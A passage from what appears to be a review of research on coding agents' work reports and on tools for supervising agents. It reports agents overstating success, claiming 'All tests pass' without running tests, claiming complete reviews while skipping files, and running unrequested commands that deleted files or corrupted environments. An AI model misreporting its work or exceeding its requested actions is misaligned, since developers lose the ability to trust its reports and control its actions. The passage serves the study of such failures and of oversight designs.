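-- Progress of the indexer
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id INTEGER, height INTEGER);
```

A routine that skips every piece of text starting with `--`, the SQL comment marker, also skips the command on the next line.

The agent had added the calls, as a diff would show. But it only inferred from them that the tables would exist, and nobody checked. Listing the tables after a restart would have exposed the mistake before the agent wrote its report.

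### Eleven kinds of false claim

Yang and colleagues collected cases like this one to find out what agents get wrong. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Because an agent may give in to a user who is mistaken, the researchers compared each claim with the log. They classified 339 claims and could not resolve another 56.

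| Kind of false claim | Claims | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Misreported observations** | **45 (13.3%)** | |
| Wrong quantity | 11 | "Pending todos: 6 → 14", when the folder held ten |
| Wrong account of an action | 13 | A chart button counted among seven places that got a tooltip, though the agent had added only the supporting import |
| Wrong check result | 21 | "All clean", based on one filtered line of a code checker's output |
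| **Misattributed evidence** | **28 (8.3%)** | |
| Wrong source | 3 | A piece of a web page traced to the wrong component |
| Wrong object | 13 | An edit to a settings list reported as a change to a different part of the interface |
| Wrong version | 12 | A fix "already on that PR", which had merged more than an hour before the fix existed |
| **Overstated success** | **235 (69.3%)** | |
| Incomplete work | 110 | "All changes are in place", though some input fields on the page were unchanged |
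| Unhandled condition | 71 | A search limit raised to 20,000, though the page still asked for 100 results |
| Partial result taken as proof | 56 | The database tables |
| **Faulty explanations** | **42 (12.4%)** | |
| Unproven cause | 25 | One audio component blamed for silence without a test that isolated it |
| Wrong technical rule | 17 | A tool said to print no closing message in its trial mode, though it does |

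Some claims belong to more than one kind, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Most of these agents had done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork.

The 69.3% for overstated success may be too high for false claims in general, because it is based on claims that users challenged, and users notice some kinds of false claim more easily than others. A user who restarts a server soon finds out that a fix failed, but few users recount a list of todos or trace where a piece of HTML came from.

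### The cost of a challenged claim

After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. In the slowest tenth of cases, the agent needed more than half an hour.

The 12.71 minutes exclude the time the user spent reading and typing, but include repairs that the project would have needed anyway. In the database case, an honest report such as "I added the calls but haven't checked that the tables exist" would mainly have prevented the failed restart and the argument. Someone would still have had to fix the routine.

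Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other SWE-chat sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely with software that still didn't work. Yang and colleagues didn't match the comparison sessions on whether the software worked, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the false claim alone.

### How often ordinary reports contain a false claim

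Because a collection of challenged claims can't show how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions. They chose one report from each session where they could, and 435 reports remained after screening. One researcher checked every report against the log and another verified the result. Of the 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

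Claims that nobody could confirm or refute didn't count as unfaithful, so the 37.24% may be too low. Because the sample took one report per session, a report from a short session was more likely to be selected than one from a long session with many reports. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample and don't extend it to all of SWE-chat.

The larger study by Tang and colleagues covers 20,574 real sessions from SWE-chat and from chat histories that developers exported with SpecStory and published. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed poorly supported ones. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

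Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 disputes (about 3,640), for example by saying an upload had succeeded when it had failed. Even if each of these disputes came from a different session, they would cover fewer than 18% of sessions.

The lower figure is compatible with the 37.24% because Tang and colleagues counted only what developers objected to in the chat. They did not count a false claim if the developer corrected the code without comment or never noticed the claim was false. The two percentages have different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of false claims that go unnoticed.

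Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The increase doesn't mean that agents misreported more often, because total episodes per user turn fell over the same period. The share was higher in terminal sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and terminal sessions became more common in the later months. The increase wasn't statistically significant within either type of session, so part of the trend may come from the changing mix of products.

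### Automatic checkers

Checking 435 reports by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to do it. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a work report, the log up to that point and checks based on the kinds of false claim in the table above. It leaves out the user's later complaints. For comparison, they also gave the model the same reports and logs with only a short request to find unfaithful claims.

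Two rates describe such a detector. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for detecting unfaithful claims and one for detecting faithful ones. It matters here because most claims are faithful. A detector that labelled every claim faithful would be correct on 79% of the claims in this test, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

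The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that 484 of the claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. The counts in the first two rows below are also calculated from those rates.

| | FaithDetector | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
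| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The improvement is large, but a one-line request is an easy method to beat. The researchers judged FaithDetector against their own labels, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector could share mistakes. FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent claimed that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The researchers accepted the claim because the log showed that the file was missing before the installation and that the installation succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards.

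Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got much worse results when they used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether a session's actions supported the claims in its report. They judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model classed 66 of them as supported, but they classed only 36 that way. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, including the result that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported.

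One rejected claim, "All tests pass", came from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. A lenient checker is a poor safeguard because it accepts the same claims a hurried developer would. Yang and colleagues suggest running a checker before the agent delivers its report, but they haven't tested whether this would change what developers do.

### What reports leave out

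Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had more success measuring omissions. They matched each claim in a session's final report to at most one call in the log, then counted the unmatched calls. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

The date-bug report does better, since its claims match three of fourteen calls, but it leaves out the installation and the deletion. The measure counts each of those omissions the same as leaving out a file read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 calls that looked irreversible, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, but they don't give the share of those that reports mention, which would be a better guide to the risk to developers.

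They also asked a model to list the kinds of action in a session using only the agent's report, then compared the list with the log. The average F1 was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. That description is generous, because a list with no wrong entries reaches an F1 of 0.20 with only 11% of the actions. This result therefore mostly confirms the first one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compare an agent's report with the plan it stated before starting. They take the share of reported steps that appear in the plan in the right order and subtract the share that appear in the log. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps appear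 in the plan in the right order, but only the edit appears in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The median score over 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports generally didn't favour the plan. But the score tended to be higher the further the agent had departed from its plan (rank correlation 0.548). Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a description of the work. Developers who do this may therefore find that the report agrees with the plan in the very sessions where the agent abandoned it.

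A very short log might produce some of this pattern, because it can include few of the actions in either the plan or the report. But the relationship stayed almost as strong when the researchers controlled for the lengths of plan, log and report. The scores compare only broad types of action, such as reading or writing, so they can't show that a particular report was false.

### A test with a known answer

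Researchers studying real sessions have to work out afterwards what an agent should have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) decided this before the agents started. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service with 221 scored files was ready for release, and asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. The files fitted within every proprietary model's context window, so lack of space couldn't explain any file those models skipped.

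A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in a tool result, even one produced by a search or a subagent. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs:

- In 366 runs, the agent reached every file.
- In 152, it missed at least one and disclosed the gap.
- In 213, it missed at least one and didn't mention it.
- In 409, it missed at least one and claimed a complete review.

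Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading report also varied by model. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed falsely that the work was complete, but in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs it did not mention the gap.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into these groups by reading each report alongside a list of the files the agent had and hadn't reached. A program had already compiled that list from the log, so this was an easier task than the one Claude Haiku failed at.

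The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that reached every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 runs when subagents were prohibited to 195 of 600 when they were required. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty, which is right for incomplete reviews. But requiring subagents still reduced the total number of misleading reports, from about 276 to 183 per 600 runs.

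The file counts that Claude Code users complained about have some value under this test. If a developer asks for a review of 221 files and the screen shows "Read 90 files", a claim to have reviewed them all looks doubtful. The count is only a hint, because a search can bring lines from many other files into the conversation.

### When the task is to build another agent

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the harder task of creating, extending or improving other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. In 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents, the coding agent said the work was complete but the records contradicted this. The same was true of 3 of 19 reports on agents tuned towards a target score. The records contradicted none of the reports in which the coding agent acknowledged partial failure.

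That is about 15%, well below the 37.24% in real sessions, but the two figures measure different things. The AgentSWE researchers counted contradicted claims of completion, while Yang and colleagues also counted wrong quantities, unproven causes and overstated claims.

In 13 of the 33 runs in which a coding agent successfully added features to an existing agent, the resulting agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored state contradicted. One of these agents, built to write documentation, left four of five required output categories empty in every test and still reported that its run was complete. Developers who commission such a program therefore have to check the reports of both the coding agent and the agent it delivers.

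### What the percentages can show about frequency

| Source | Kind of evidence | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Real sessions | Sampled reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 162 of 435 |
| Tang and colleagues | Real sessions | Developer complaints that concern inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% of 16,118 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Real sessions | Actions that the report refers to | 9.4% on average |
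| Smyth and colleagues | Designed test | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% of 774 |
| AgentSWE | Designed test | Final reports with a contradicted claim of completion | 9 of 61 |

The first row is the best available estimate of how often a developer receives a false or unsupported claim, because it comes from work that developers wanted done and the researchers didn't select reports based on complaints. However, the data come from public projects and sessions that developers agreed to share, and most involve Claude Code.

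The designed tests can't provide such an estimate, because their rates depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that fixes one date function has far fewer chances to skip a file. The 80.4% rate therefore applies to long reviews that the agent hasn't finished.

Designed tests are better than real sessions for comparing models because each model gets the same tasks. In real sessions, a model with a higher rate of false claims might have had harder tasks. The tests also show that agents make false claims even when there is no confusing user, broken tool or missing file to explain them.

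### Which record exposes which false claim

Developers can catch false claims about what the code contains by reading the diff. In one of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. Claims about how many files changed are even easier to check, because Git can count them in a second. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report of 39 modified files in a session whose log showed only a few edits.

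A diff is weaker evidence about changes that the agent should have made but didn't. For the search limit, the diff would show the new value of 20,000, as the agent reported. It wouldn't show the page that still asked for 100 results, because the agent didn't change that page. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to know that the page set its own limit.

A reviewer needs the session log to verify an agent's claims that it ran tests or checks or read files, because these actions usually leave no trace in the code. The log shows whether a test command ran before the agent reported "All tests pass" and which files it opened before it claimed to have reviewed them all. It also shows what a result refers to. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the log was for an older commit. OpenAI's terminal citations for Codex could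 help a reviewer find such a result quickly, if the model cited it.

Sometimes the log shows that a claim is unsupported, but not that it is false. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it connects to, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then wrote that the plugin should start normally, though the log shows that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. When the user did, it hung.

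Neither the diff nor the log can settle a claim about conditions that nobody has tested, such as the American supplier's invoices in the date example. In AgentSWE, eleven runs finished development with scores of 90 or more on the example cases, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on new cases. If a report had quoted the first score, both the diff and the log would have supported it. They can't settle claims about causes either. To find out whether one audio component caused the silence, someone has to test that component separately.

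Other claims can be checked only against another service's records. The log can show that a push succeeded, but GitHub's page shows whether the pull request had already merged. For old sessions, even those records may not help, because the server or the data is no longer as the agent described it. This is one reason some of the claims Yang and colleagues collected stayed unresolved.

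## Studies that gave developers different views of an agent's work

The session log may contain the evidence against a false work report, but somebody has to find it there. Researchers have begun to test whether a different view of a run helps. Their studies measure three different outcomes, which the date bug can illustrate:

- **Knowing what the agent did.** The developer can tell that the agent installed `freezegun`, ran the tests twice and deleted a file.
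- **Understanding the code.** The developer can explain how `parse_date` now separates the day from the month, and what it would do with an American invoice.
- **Catching an unwanted action.** The developer notices the deletion and stops it, or at least repairs the damage.

A developer can achieve one of these without the others. For example, they may fully understand the changed line but never learn about the deletion, or see the delete command and still let it run.

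### Fourteen questions about one recorded run

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) came closest to testing whether people can reconstruct a run. Its debugger, made for people who build coding agents, displays a run as two columns of chat messages, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and the tools. A language model shortens each message to one sentence, and users can click to read the full text. A side panel shows the code changes after every tool call, so users can see what the project looked like partway through the run.

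The study had twelve participants, six computer science students and six PhD candidates. Hutter and Pradel divided them into two groups of six with similar backgrounds. One group used AgentStepper, and the other got the console output and the log files, which all six chose to read in VS Code.

Participants all examined the same run of SWE-agent, a research agent, which had to add income tracking to a small finance program. The agent added the new files, then got stuck repeating the same edit to an existing file until the run ended. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about the run. Some were very close to what a developer would ask about the date bug, such as which Python packages the agent had installed. Others were about what it changed when it first edited `cli.py`, or how it reacted to the output of its first test run.

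The median score was 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the log files, though these figures are described as means in the paper's abstract. With six people in each group, a three-point gap is no evidence of a difference, and Hutter and Pradel don't claim a significant one. Scores varied widely in both groups, and people who knew more about agents tended to score higher.

The 64% may be the more useful figure. These participants had detailed logs, 25 minutes and no other tasks, yet they missed about a third of the available points. They may have lost some points by answering briefly, because the grading scheme gave up to five points for detail. They also had only three minutes to get used to their tools. Even so, a complete log evidently doesn't guarantee that a reader can answer questions about the run in a reasonable time.

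### When a tool result is wrong

The same participants then had 12 minutes for each of two harder tasks, in which they looked for a harness bug that had made a run fail. For each bug, one of the six people using the log files found it, compared with three of the five using AgentStepper. Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew both agents.

One of these bugs would mislead anyone who relies on a session log. RepairAgent, an agent that fixes faulty programs, kept proposing changes to a Java library. Its harness returned a success message for the edit but never changed the file, so the log would show a tool call and a matching result. AgentStepper compares the project's files after each call, so its users could see that nothing had changed. Agentforce's hidden Git repository, which also saves the project after every tool use, would allow the same check.

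Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant advantage for AgentStepper on both bug-finding tasks, but the counts they publish are too small to support this for either task alone. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for one of six participants against three of five. Combining the tasks lowers it to about 0.07, but this treats each participant's two answers as if they came from different people. AgentStepper may well help, but it would take a larger study to establish that.

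Participants using AgentStepper were also less frustrated, averaging 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 for those reading log files. This could matter more at work than in a timed study, because a frustrated developer at work can stop reading.

The study is about people who debug agents, which limits what we can learn from it about ordinary users of Claude Code or Copilot. Ordinary users rarely need to find a fault in the harness. They want to know what happened to their project and their machine, and unlike the participants, they usually know the project. The one-sentence summaries can also be wrong, because a model writes them.

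### A map of the code after a large change

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave developers a diagram of an agent's changes to a program's structure. It draws the program's parts as boxes and the connections between them as arrows, and after an agent's edit it marks which are new, changed or gone. Developers can start with the whole system and zoom in to single components.

Twelve people used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. Seven were PhD students in computer science, two were software engineers, and the others were a master's student, a physicist and a mechanical engineer. All regularly worked with coding agents. The study had no comparison group.

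Several participants noticed changes they hadn't asked for. One asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". Rasoi's summary of the change included a "-1", and the participant discovered that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. An ordinary diff would also have shown the deleted lines, but a reader could easily have missed them among the additions.

Another participant asked an agent to split a web application into modules and opened Rasoi before running the result. The map contained no new boxes, although new modules should have added some. When the participant ran the application, it was broken.

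Participants returned to Rasoi after large changes, such as a code reorganisation, or after failed attempts to fix a bug, rather than keeping it open while the agent worked. Eight of the twelve agreed that it was most useful at specific moments. Sahni and colleagues conclude that tools should offer this information when the developer is ready to judge a change, not continuously.

That advice is sound for code, which remains after the run, but it works less well for commands. By the time a developer opened a map of the date fix, `/tmp/invoices.csv` would be gone, and the map wouldn't include it anyway because it covers only the project.

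Ten participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, and only two said it increased their trust in the agent. This combination seems healthy if their confidence was justified, but nobody tested whether they understood the code better, and developers probably overrate their own understanding. Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that their study design can't separate the effect of Rasoi from that of an ordinary diff or a written summary.

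Another weakness is that the coding agent supplies the data for the map. Rasoi's instructions tell the agent to write a structured description of the code after each version, and a program validates the file before Rasoi draws it. If the agent misses a connection or describes one that doesn't exist, the map will probably contain the same mistake. The map is still better evidence than a closing message, because the agent has to describe the whole program in a fixed format and can't choose only the parts that went well. A comparison that an ordinary program computes from the source files would be better still.

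### What developers looked at in 2025

For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 developers at Microsoft work with Cursor's agent in early 2025. The developers chose 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to and sent the agent 269 prompts. The researchers recorded which parts of the agent's work the developers looked at, but they didn't compare views, because everyone had the same display.

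The developers followed the agent's steps live for 84% of their prompts, but afterwards they went back over how it had searched the project and chosen files for only 7% of its responses. When a response changed code, they read the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time.

These developers therefore learned which files the agent read mostly during the run. If that habit is common, most developers won't see a file name that appears only after a click. This supports the Claude Code users who wanted the names on screen during the run.

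The 84% figure is dated, though, because agent runs are much longer now than they were with Cursor 0.47 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was probably high even for its time, since most of the developers had never used an agent like this and they worked for about an hour, thinking aloud, with a researcher present. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed that summer rarely watched their agents.

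Watching the agent didn't always prevent damage. The agent ran commands in 10% of cases where the prompt hadn't asked for any. One developer was reading a test log when the agent started new tests on its own, and the log disappeared. Another had to abandon an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the project's environment. At one point in the session, the same developer saw the agent going the wrong way but waited for it to finish, afraid of breaking something. A better display wouldn't have helped then, because the developer already knew what the agent was doing and didn't feel able to stop it.

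Developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of those with three or fewer.

### Working code that its developer can't explain

The ten developers in *Beyond the Prompt* worked with Copilot in March 2026 on a golf application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes to build a form for creating tournaments. The task had six steps and 136 automated tests, and they couldn't start a step until the previous one passed its tests.

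After each step, they answered one question about how they had worked with Copilot and one about how the resulting code worked. Three language models graded the first answer from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, comparing the second with the code the developer had committed. The researchers refined the grading rules until the models largely agreed.

One developer passed 112 tests, exactly the number in the first four steps, but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding of the first two steps. "I didn't really look at any files," this developer said. Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. The other eight scored high on both measures or low on both, so working code usually, but not always, indicated understanding.

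The five developers with the higher understanding scores spent on average 16 percentage points more of the session watching the agent work. Four of them also passed many tests, and those four spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent and only 1.5% looking at the code. They may have learned how the code worked from the agent's steps and from trying out the application. It could also be the other way round, since a developer who understands the task will find the agent's steps more interesting to watch. With only ten participants, the study can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

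The study had separate questions about the work and the code, which few others have, but the comparison of the two groups uses the sum of the scores. We therefore can't tell from it whether some developers knew what they and the agent had done without understanding the code. The question about the work was also so broad that a developer could get full marks for a coherent account of the approach and decisions without naming any command the agent ran.

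According to Salerno and colleagues, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that students with coding agents did better at first on their tasks but understood the code less well. Experienced developers might lose less understanding, because they can recognise more of what the agent writes. Neither study varied the display, so they don't show whether a better view of the agent's steps would close the gap.

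### Asking about every action, some actions or categories

Two experiments tested when an agent should ask a person. In neither did the participants supervise a coding agent.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the person's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

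Some participants approved or refused every action. Others saw and decided on only the actions that a model had flagged. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model flags actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
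| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved at a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from approving every action remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model's flags did not. The rules themselves let few unrequested actions run. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category refused those actions without seeing a prompt, which partly explains the high approval rate but not why the group blocked fewer actions overall.

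The model flagged all seven unrequested actions for the person to decide on, so it made no dangerous mistakes in this test. People then approved 142 of the 308 prompts. Claude Code's auto mode would normally have blocked the flagged actions instead of asking.

People may want an action they didn't request. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was hardly an error. The timesheet deletion is a better test of whether people catch unwanted actions, and 12 of the 34 approved it even though the prompt described it in plain words. The participants had no real timesheet to lose and received $10 for about 11 minutes of work, so people at work might be more careful.

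All three groups read the same descriptions, so Yan's results compare ways of deciding and can't show which display works better. They suggest that a clear description alone won't make people refuse. If about a third of people approve an action described as "permanently delete", rewriting `rm /tmp/invoices.csv` as a plain sentence would probably leave many approvals unchanged. Developers have an advantage over these participants because they know their own projects.

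### Checking halfway or at the end

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people from a university community. The paper describes the participants' experience with AI but not their jobs or fields of study, so some may have been programmers. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game, all with a simulated agent.

Each participant tried two arrangements. In one, they checked the agent's work only at the end. In the other, the agent paused at points chosen by a formula. If something was wrong, the participant looked back through the steps, marked the first bad one, and the agent redid everything from there.

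The formula places checks where the expected total time is lowest, given how long people need to check, to find an error and to wait for repeated steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. The chance that ten steps are all correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With one check at the end, an error in step 2 means redoing nine steps. Adding a check after step 5 takes a few seconds but reduces that to four steps.

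Pausing for checks during the task cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. Nearly all of the reduction came from tasks with early errors, where checks cut the time by about 29%. Checks cut the time by about 2% when the error came in the middle, and made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With an agent that fails less often, more checks would find nothing and the saving would shrink. The formula also assumes that the agent can repeat a step, as it can with a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

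In the date bug, a pause after call 9 would have let the developer see the `freezegun` installation while it was still easy to undo. A pause after call 14 would have come too late to save the file that call deleted, so only a prompt before the call would have helped.

### No comparison of the displays that developers use

The studies leave large gaps when their measures are sorted by the three outcomes:

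| Study | Knowing what the agent did | Understanding the code | Catching an unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel | 14 questions about one run | No measure | No measure; participants looked for harness bugs |
| Sahni and colleagues | No measure | Participants' own ratings | Individual cases, no rate |
| Kumar and colleagues | What people looked at, not what they knew | No measure | How often people stopped the agent |
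| *Beyond the Prompt* | A broad explanation of the work | An explanation scored against the code | No measure |
| Yan | No measure | No code in the task | Seven unrequested actions |
| Zhou and colleagues | No measure | No code in the task | Time needed to correct errors |

None of these studies compares the displays that coding agents ship with. For example, none compares Claude Code's "Read 3 files" with a list of the three file names, or Cursor's folded view with Codex's event history. Arguments about those displays therefore still rely on complaints, vendors' statements and reasoning from examples.

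*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, using one of four interfaces. The simplest was a conventional prompt, and a second added the action's arguments. The other two also showed the relevant policy and the earlier actions. One listed those actions by time, and the other linked them by their combined consequences. These two interfaces contained the same facts, so any difference in results between them would come from the arrangement alone.

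Disputes about shipped displays mix these two questions. Replacing file names with a count removes facts from the screen, whereas Cursor's option to show commands singly or in groups mainly changes how the developer reaches the same facts. An experiment could test both with one recorded run of the date bug. Each developer would watch it in one of several displays, then say which packages the agent had installed and what it had deleted, explain the new line in `parse_date`, and report anything they would have stopped. The experiment would need far more than six people per display, since even a gap between 17% and 60% was hard to distinguish from chance in AgentStepper's small groups.
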